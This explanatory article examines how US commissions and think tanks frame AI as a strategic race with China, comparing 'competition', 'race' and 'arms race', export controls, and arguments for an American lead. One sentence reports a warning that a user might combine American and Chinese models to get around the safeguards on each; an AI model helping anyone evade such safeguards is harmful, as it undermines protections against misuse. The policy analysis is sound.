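# National Security Analysts and the Framing of AI as Strategic Competition with China

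## The analysts, their institutions and the basic terms

Since about 2017, think tanks, university centres and official commissions in Washington and allied capitals have described artificial intelligence (AI) as a field of strategic competition with China. Strategic competition is a lasting rivalry between states for relative power, across many fields and with no agreed end. National security analysts write these institutions' studies, and they examine AI mainly for its effect on state power and defence. Catastrophic-risk experts examine AI mainly for its potential to cause mass harm through misuse or loss of human control. The two groups compete for the attention of the same officials and sometimes work together.

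Some observers see the security analysts as experts who reached a common judgement from the evidence, while others think they supply arguments to governments and companies that wanted the resulting policies anyway. Any attempt to settle this disagreement has to start with who set up the analysts' institutions and what they were meant to find out.

### The commissions

The best-known of these bodies, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), no longer exists. Congress created it in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018). NSCAI's mandate, according to the *Preface* to its final report, was to recommend ways of advancing AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United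 States". Congress told the commissioners to study national competitiveness and how to keep a technological advantage, along with ethics, workforce training, data standards and the risks of military use. The idea of a contest was therefore already in the commission's mandate when it began work.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had fifteen commissioners. Members of Congress appointed twelve of them, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one, HSToday reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. NSCAI published the name of each commissioner's sponsor, and Schmidt's was Mac Thornberry, the Republican who then led the House Armed Services Committee. Four commissioners worked for companies that sell computing services to governments: Andy Jassy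 of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. The others came from universities, laboratories, venture capital and past public office.

The commission worked from March 2019 until October 2021. Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, thanked government departments in NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* for lending it civilian and military staff. The commission held five public plenary sessions, totalling about 15 hours, and put more than 700 pages of drafts online for comment. Some of this openness resulted from a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, which sued for access in 2019. A federal judge ruled in June 2020 that the commission had to hold open meetings. In a press release that EPIC (2020) filed as an exhibit, the commission described its job as reviewing advances in AI and making recommendations,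 including on how to organise the federal government better.

The final report appeared in March 2021 with the agreement of all fifteen members. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work gave its central warning: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, but did not explain in the letter how they had measured either. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says China could overtake the United States within a decade "if current trends do not change". The commissioners wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also asked for a White House council on technology competition under the vice president, and for an academy to train digital specialists for government. They recommended controls on chipmaking machines, among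 other measures on chips, and wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025.

A forecast of this kind is hard to test. The commissioners warned that the United States would fall behind if nothing changed, and in the same document listed the changes they wanted. If the country stays ahead, they can say their advice worked.

The second commission is older and permanent. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security and to recommend action, according to the website that carries USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). That assignment makes the commission unlikely to conclude that the ties have no effect on security. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a trade law firm's note on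 the commission's 28 recommendations from 2025, mentions its "generally hardline stance". The commission made its boldest proposal on AI in November 2024, when its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence.

### The private bodies

Four days after NSCAI closed, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private think tank within his family's philanthropy. He modeled it on a Rockefeller study project that Henry Kissinger had led in the 1950s. SCSP continues the commission's work and extends it to other technologies. Three of the executives on NSCAI's *Staff List*, Bajraktari, Michael Gable and Angela Ponmakha, went on to run SCSP, and much of the staff moved with them. Work became an adviser, as did Thornberry, the congressman who had put Schmidt forward for NSCAI. The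 open-meetings law that bound NSCAI does not apply to SCSP.

Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the main example of a university centre in this field, in 2019. Its first director, Jason Matheny, was an NSCAI commissioner at the same time. Its researchers work with public data and Chinese-language documents, and spend a good deal of time explaining AI to the press. In autumn 2026, CSET listed an op-ed by Sam Bresnick on the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and television interviews in which Helen Toner discussed the race with China and calls to slow AI down.

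The defence think tanks are closer to the Pentagon and to the people who expect to serve in it. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, who have both held senior government posts, founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2007. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), founded in 1962, covers a wider range of foreign policy. In a typical report, CNAS (2025) advised the government in July 2025 to enforce export controls more strictly and to make the United States the preferred AI partner of countries that have not chosen a side.

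RAND grew out of an Air Force research project after the Second World War and still does much of its work under government contracts, some of them to run research centres for the defence department. Its clients therefore have a large say in which questions it studies. The Hudson Institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) engage in advocacy more openly. They state their views about American power and argue for policies that fit them.

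These types often overlap in practice. Work ran CNAS before he went to the Pentagon, and he later served at both NSCAI and SCSP. Flournoy has also advised SCSP. Matheny became president of RAND in 2022. FDD hosted Schmidt and Bajraktari in 2023 for a discussion of what should follow NSCAI. Even commissions can now be private. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, convened its own AI commission, and its *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the members' "cohesion, consensus, and shared purpose" as a finding in its favour. This much overlap fits either account of the analysts, because people move in the same circles whether they share expertise or patrons.

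### What they produce

None of these bodies can pass a law, refuse a licence or buy a weapon. They rely on officials to do these things, and they design their products to be easy for officials to act on.

Most of the work begins as a report, which its authors then present to Congress in person. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) presented NSCAI's final recommendations to two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021, the same month the commission published them. Some products are closer to being law. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) includes a funding table and an appendix of legislative language that a congressional office could paste into a bill. The commissioners also supplied draft executive orders with the final report. They wrote that Congress had already adopted a number of their recommendations in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, though this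 is their own account and Congress might have done the same without them.

Analysts also brief officials in private and receive briefings themselves. By November 2019, NSCAI had received more than 200, some of them classified. Analysts also run war games, in which players take the parts of opposing governments and make decisions as a crisis unfolds. SCSP and RAND ran a series in 2023 on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, to see which commercial technologies might help the island defend itself. Such games are useful for finding options that planners have missed, but they are poor evidence of how likely a war is, since the designers assume the war at the start.

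These institutions may matter most for the people they send into government. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by a critic of American policy, traces the Biden administration's export controls to several former CSET officials in the White House and the Commerce Department, who also influenced the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. The essayist thinks the controls are a costly mistake and so has a reason to stress how few people were behind them. Still, an analyst who takes a government job gains legal power that a think tank lacks.

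### Framing, compute, AGI and export controls

Framing means describing an issue so that one problem, cause and remedy stand out over others. For example, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), calls AI "a new pillar of strategic competition."

Chinese open-weight models illustrate how framing works. Developers of open-weight AI models publish the learned numbers inside them, called weights, so that anyone can download and run the models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the wide use of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy as a security problem. It attributed this use to a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, helped by capabilities that Chinese developers had extracted from American models. Its proposed remedies included building an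 American alternative. A business might describe the same models as cheap software. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper, noted that in January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index at about a quarter of the price. A catastrophic-risk expert might ask whether someone in any country could use a downloaded model to help make a weapon. All three descriptions can be true. A frame selects some facts and omits others, so it can mislead without containing a false statement, and asking what it leaves out is a useful check. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* applies that check to the American debate on AI competition, which it says is conducted through a "narrow lens" of chips, frontier models and cloud computing.

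Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. Because that definition shifts with the technology, it is hard to use in legislation, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that laws most often use a stand-in, the amount of compute, or processing power, that went into training. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) describes compute as the computing resources, such as specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Luong gives the training compute for Grok 4, an American model of 2025, as about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max of the same year as 1.5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of roughly 33 to 1. The ratio does not measure the models' relative performance, and Luong reports that Chinese models came much closer to American ones in performance than in compute.

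Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and the official definitions are loose. The USCC defines AGI, in wording Luong repeats from the 2024 annual report, as systems that are as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. These are two different standards, because a system could equal an ordinary person in every domain long before it beat the best specialist at every task. A government that set out to "acquire" AGI would need to know which standard it was funding.

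Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* often appears in English as AGI. Luong argues that in Chinese documents the term refers to broadly capable AI, with goals such as higher factory productivity, and does not equate such systems with human intelligence. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, went further in *Written Testimony*, telling a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want a general-purpose technology to spread through the economy. An American who reads "AGI" in a translated plan may therefore think China is racing toward a goal that the plan does not contain.

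Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. American rules for advanced chips use measures such as total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the size of the data it handles in each operation. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains that the controls target compute because China has plenty of data, factories and skilled people, whereas compute is scarce and its supply chain can be controlled. Some steps in that chain are chokepoints, which are so concentrated that a few states can deny others access to them. For instance, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

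### From 2017 to the end of 2026

China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, which aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. NSCAI and CSET both began work in 2019. NSCAI reported in March 2021, and SCSP succeeded it that October. The United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close in capability to the leading American models, and that August Beijing made spreading AI through the economy its central aim in the "AI+ Initiative". On 18 November 2026 USCC sent Congress 30 recommendations. One would require exporters to certify that advanced chips sold to China do not use up capacity the United States needs, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee published its report on Chinese models two days later.

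## What competition, race and arms race each claim

Analysts and officials in Washington often use "competition", "race" and "arms race" interchangeably. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence research institute, writes of "technological competition, called a tech-race by some commentators". But the three terms imply different claims, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

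Competition is the weakest claim. It requires only that each state counts the other's gain in power as its own loss, and it has no agreed end. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, took this view in an interview rebroadcast on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He called competition a "chronic condition" of relations with China and wanted the two countries to manage it, competing hard while keeping enough guardrails to prevent a conflict.

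In a race, both states want the same thing, can tell when one of them has it, and benefit greatly from getting it first. The American and Soviet attempts to land a person on the Moon came close to this. Someone who believes AI is a race has a reason to resent every delay, including delays for safety testing, because second place is worth little. Losing a year in one field is acceptable to someone who believes AI is only a competition, because a state can make it up in another.

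A rivalry is an arms race only if each side builds up weapons in response to the other. It doesn't need a finish line. Britain and Germany built battleships against each other before 1914, and no particular number of ships would have ended the contest.

### How often writers use each term

Researchers who count these terms have mostly counted them together. For CSET's *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, covering 2012 to 2019. They looked for a "competition" frame, which included any description of AI development as a race between governments or companies, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" or "AI rivalry". The number of articles with the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

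The researchers also sorted the uses by purpose. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to argue for change or criticised it. In the United States, the people most often associated with arguing for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

In *Contending Frames*, a larger follow-up, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and compared four frames.

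| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four, but only 2.6% of the AI articles used any of them. Much of the rest was financial reporting.

The competition figure is also hard to interpret. The search counted a use whenever a word such as "battle", "rivalry", "competition" or "superiority" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, accounted for 380 of the 1,702 uses, more than any other source. Many of those releases probably concern business rivals, so the total is a poor measure of how often journalists describe an arms race between states. Both CSET studies end before the American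 chip controls of October 2022.

*International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024) treats racing and war as separate frames. Stone collected 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The four dominant frames in the sample were "Journey", "Journey-Race", "War" and "Building".

### Scharre's case against the arms race

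Paul Scharre, then director of studies at CNAS, made the fullest argument against the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He starts from the point that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. He still thinks leadership in AI matters. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by 7%, and economic strength of that kind later became military strength. He argues that most of the advantage comes from civilian use, which a count of weapons would not measure.

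Armed forces also use AI, so Scharre applied a test from Michael Wallace's 1979 article "Arms Races and Escalation". Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their military rivalry. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5% growth and in about three at 25%.

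Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capability and linked policies, but not the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited a Bloomberg estimate of about 1% and said that spending at that level meant AI was not even a priority.

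This argument has a gap, because Wallace's test concerns growth and Scharre's figure is a share of the budget. The share still supports Scharre's conclusion. If AI takes up 0.7% of a budget, doubling AI spending raises the total by less than 1%, so AI could not have pushed American military spending past Wallace's threshold.

The figure is now out of date. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, of which $46 billion is for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". The $58.5 billion is 3.9% of the whole request, but it covers a wider category than the one Bloomberg measured. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a request of $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics.

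The full request of $1.5 trillion is 44% above the year before, according to MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*. That increase would easily pass Wallace's threshold, but $350 billion of the request depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress. Without that money, the rise is about 9%. Wallace's definition also requires a similar surge in Chinese spending, and the rivalry must be the cause of both increases. American spending alone therefore cannot prove an arms race, though it can no longer rule one out as it could when Scharre wrote in 2021.

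In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many uses, and often prefer "technology race". They also accept that a technology race could include an arms race in military AI.

Scharre prefers to call the military contest a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another less secure and provoke a response. For example, one navy might automate its defences to react faster. Its rival would then have less time to decide, so it would automate too. Both would end up with little human control over the fighting, and neither would gain an advantage. This can happen even when spending is low.

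He also worries that talk of a race will weaken testing. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), a summary of his Foreign Affairs essay, argues that the main danger is that countries which believe they are racing will rush out unsafe systems. His best evidence comes from an older programme, the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. That pressure did not come from a foreign rival, so the case shows that armed forces reduce testing under pressure, but not that a race with China would make them do so.

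In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre described the contest between the two militaries as one of adoption. He supposed that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months. If the American military is five or perhaps ten years behind the best available AI, a one-year lead in the laboratory is of little use to it. The contest depends on which military reorganises itself to use the technology well, and he does not think either side has a clear advantage there. "Competition" describes this better than "race", since no military ever finishes adopting technology.

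### Several races, or several fields of competition

Kyle Chan, the Brookings analyst who told Congress that China's policymakers are not aiming at AGI, still uses the word "race", but in the plural. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), the version of his testimony that Brookings published, describes Chinese companies and officials as running races in efficiency, adoption and physical integration. He concedes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

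Efficiency is partly a response to that shortage. Chinese laboratories rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They also rely heavily on quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on less hardware. Adoption means getting people to use the models, and Chinese developers pursue it by giving many models away. Physical integration means putting AI into cars, drones and robots. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

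None of these has a finish line, so by the strict definition they are fields of competition. China is not alone in them, since Chan notes that American laboratories also work on quantization and that Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving cars. His evidence supports the narrower claim that the two countries concentrate on different areas and that a lead in one may not carry over to another.

It is also unclear who leads in adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* questions whether China has any advantage in spreading AI through its economy, because surveys comparing the two countries contradict one another.

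### Remler's absolute risk

Chan's objection to the race framing is that analysts look at too few contests. Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department before he joined CNAS, objects that they spend too much effort working out who is ahead. In CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), he proposes measuring what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, because a system that can run a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better.

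Remler argues that policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. The size of the lead does not show how much danger the United States faces. On a hypothetical test of hacking skill, a score above 50 might mean that a system can do serious damage. If the best American model scores 90 and the best Chinese model 60, the United States leads by 30 points and is still in danger. If they score 45 and 44, the lead has almost gone but neither model is dangerous yet. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. When he wrote, the department had published three.

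One strength of the proposal is that evidence could count against it, since a model either reaches a threshold or does not. But the same threshold applies to every country's models. If a level of hacking skill is dangerous in a Chinese model, it is also dangerous in an American model that criminals can use. Remler accepts that any capable system without safeguards poses some risks, but he attributes the most serious ones to the Chinese Communist Party's control over developers. That is a judgement about intentions, which no capability test can settle. Some of his risks are also relative rather than tied to a fixed threshold. For example, whether developing countries come to rely on Chinese AI depends largely on how its price and quality compare with those of the American alternative.

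### Hard cases

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is strategic competition with a deadline, although the date and rank make it look like the best evidence for a race. A country can gain leadership and lose it again, and nothing in particular happens in 2030 that would end the contest. Chan describes the plan's practical aims as bringing AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI too, but that alone does not make an arms race, in which countries arm in response to a rival.

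The AI+ initiative fits the description of a race even less well. Premier Li Qiang introduced it in March 2024, and the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for it in August 2025. Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition* lists the targets as adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. These targets resemble finish lines, but China could meet them all without beating anyone, and the United States could reach the same levels without taking anything from China. An American analyst may still reasonably care about the result, since Scharre's history of industrialisation suggests that wide adoption eventually adds to national power.

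Chinese developers let American companies freely download their models, which a state in a winner-take-all race for AI would not be expected to allow. Their behaviour makes more sense as competition for users and influence, and by that measure they have done well. According to CNAS (2026), Chinese models rose from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Third parties can also download the models, a danger that Remler's approach includes but the framing of a two-country contest leaves out. Chan warns that such a user might combine American and Chinese models to get around the safeguards on each.

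The last case is a rival that is behind but still dangerous. Remler's thresholds cover part of this case, since a model can trail the leader by months and still do harm. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that being behind can itself be dangerous, because China's military might take more risks with unreliable systems if it feels it has to catch up. However, the Chinese officers he has talked to are wary of AI and want people to stay in control of it. He can imagine an autonomous boat or drone causing a collision near Taiwan, but doubts this alone would start a war. If he is right about the motive, a longer American lead could make such accidents more likely.

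## The argument that the United States must stay ahead

Chan and Remler think Washington pays too much attention to who is winning in AI. Many of their colleagues think the lead matters more than anything else, because they expect AI to give lasting power to the country that develops the most advanced systems first. Three documents from 2024 and 2025 argue this in full.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes the shortest version of the argument. Its top recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give the industry's orders a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill them ahead of almost everything else. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, a secret programme under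 army control that built the atomic bomb, this one would leave the work with private companies and pay them to do it faster.

All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but its summary of the evidence on AI is less alarming than its recommendation. The commissioners found that the United States was ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and that China had had "mixed success". They listed Chinese work on AI for economic growth and for military uses such as drones, but did not mention a Chinese AGI programme. On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

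Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had set out a much longer argument that June in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He wants the democracies to reach superintelligence about two years before China, then offer Beijing a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI.

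Bill Drexel's argument relies much less on superintelligence. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), he examines the norms of war, the power of states over their citizens, genetic engineering and catastrophic risk. He rates the chance of cooperation with China as negligible on state power, low on war and genetics, and medium-low on catastrophic risk. Since he expects little from negotiation, he wants the United States to get far enough ahead to shape the rules itself.

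Put together, the three documents yield an argument with five premises:

1. Advanced AI will add greatly to military and economic power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission expects the country that leads in key technologies to "tip the balance of power in its favor".
2. A lead can last or compound, above all through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.
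3. China seeks that lead and could take it. Remler, in his CNAS report on Chinese models, describes a Communist Party that wants an advantage in every part of the AI supply chain.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse for free societies than an American one. Drexel fears that humanity's technological future would fall to "a brutal authoritarian regime".
5. Hurrying costs less than losing. Drexel accepts that advocates of AI safety fear a race, but says it has already begun and that there are "no better feasible alternatives".

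The case for racing depends on all five premises. Someone who accepts only the first and fourth has a reason to want American AI to do well, but no reason to hurry.

### How much power AI adds

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, stealth and similar technology. If superintelligence compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, he reasons, a lead of one to three years could produce an equally one-sided war.

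However, the coalition won with equipment that its members had already built, paid for and trained on. The example shows the value of a lead in deployed technology, which may be much smaller than the lead in the laboratory. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon and CNAS's Paul Scharre to argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. If Scharre is right that the American military may be five to ten years behind the best available AI, a three-year lead could disappear before any soldier used it.

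Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would speed up production too, because robots would build the factories. He also predicts that it could defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missile launchers, and factories would make thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Fearon, as Rendall and colleagues report, thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to get round them, but nobody can test either prediction yet.

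A modest version of the premise is much easier to defend. General-purpose technologies have shifted power between states before, as Scharre's figures on industrialisation show, and it would be odd if AI were an exception. But the country that starts such a shift can gain less from it than it hoped. Drexel himself observes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was short-lived, and that nuclear energy did little for either economy.

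### Whether a lead lasts

Most technological leads shrink as others copy the leader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains why some experts expect any lead in AI to keep growing instead. At some point AI systems could do most or all of the work of AI research, so the supply of human experts would no longer limit progress. Better systems would then design still better ones, and might also ease compute shortages by designing better chips. The leader could also apply these systems to weapons.

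In a made-up example, two laboratories each double the capability of their AI every year, and one is a year ahead, so its AI is twice as capable. Once a laboratory's AI can do the research, its capability grows tenfold a year. When the follower reaches that point, a year after the leader, the leader's AI is ten times as capable. But the follower is still only a year behind, and in another year it will have what the leader has now, unless the leader stops it.

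Besides doing good research, a country seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have to use its brief lead to halt other countries' programmes, by force or by threat. Amadori and colleagues describe both possibilities. An American government that wanted the lead only for safety would still have to coerce China, or convince China that it could. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the example of the atomic bomb, on which the United States could not keep its monopoly. Chinese laboratories would probably reach superintelligence soon after American ones, so the United States would have no monopoly unless its advantage was decisive immediately.

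One reason Chinese firms follow so closely is distillation, in which a developer puts large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Remler calls this "adversarial distillation" when Chinese firms do it to American models, and says it reproduces much of their ability at a fraction of the cost. He also reports that GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, scored just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests. Theft would be even faster than distillation. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain a laboratory's most important algorithmic secrets in a one-hour call, and that a thief who took the weights of an automated AI researcher could start their own intelligence explosion.

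The usual reply is that this applies only to laboratories that sell access to their models and guard them badly. A company that had automated its research could keep its best system for internal use, where no competitor could query it. Aschenbrenner wants much tighter security, also to prevent copying. Copying also takes time, and if a lead of a few months is decisive, even a good copy will arrive too late.

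That reply is coherent, but it relies on an acceleration that no one has yet seen in full. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. GLM-5's test scores are an early sign against that prediction, though such scores are only a rough measure and later models could still bear it out. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, belief in a lasting advantage drives hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending.

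### Whether China is running this race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks from AI, disputes the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and the lasting dominance it would bring. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He made a similar case in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). His claim is only about the race to superintelligence. China could have no interest in that goal and still compete hard in chips, robots and exports.

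One of his co-authors set out much of the evidence in May 2026, in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's AI+ initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. A state programme to build AGI would probably need to pool the country's compute, and the government has made no concerted effort to do so. Its main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and some think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

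The article also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman had a motive to exaggerate, but the claim could still have been true, so the Chinese evidence matters more than his motive.

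Some of the evidence about China is weaker than it looks. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Zhipu is a start-up, so its fundraising is little evidence of what the largest Chinese companies can spend. Chan's figures for Alibaba and four American companies are a fairer comparison and also show a very large gap.

Those who believe the United States is in a race with China first cite the stated goals of Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective, as Amadori and colleagues note, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have expressed the same ambition. Remler thinks such statements reveal more about national policy in China than they might in the United States, because a 2017 Chinese law requires every organisation to assist the intelligence services and no company can refuse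 the Party.

They can also cite the newer 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, which puts AI first in its list of frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy. The plan also says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this cautious phrase as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach, and the Chinese term for general AI is broader than "AGI". A promise to explore is poor evidence of a crash programme, but it goes beyond anything in the AI+ initiative and makes it harder to argue that AGI has no place in Chinese policy.

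Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", China could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He did not claim that China was already racing. He estimated that Huawei's chips gave two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's, an extra cost that a determined state could afford. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He admitted that how many chips Chinese factories could make was an open question.

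The evidence that China could mount a serious effort is stronger than the evidence that it has decided to. An American policy based on what China could do might lead it to make that decision. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story takes hold. Transformer reports a small example from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House released its AI Action Plan, which begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant complained that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

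### Who would misuse a lead

Aschenbrenner's fear about China is that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. A ruler with robotic forces would not depend, as past rulers did, on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and could use AI to watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the Chinese leadership intends, and judges it by its record, including the detention of about a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. His defence of democracy is more modest than his title suggests, because he is unsure which values are right and so prefers a system that can find and correct its mistakes.

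Aschenbrenner's description of permanent rule would apply to any government. Obedient machines would remove the same check on an American president. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home, and Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winning state could be sure of its own stability. Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to hold, and it does give Americans courts, elections and a free press, which Chinese citizens lack. But those institutions would have to control a technology that, by his own account, makes them easy to ignore.

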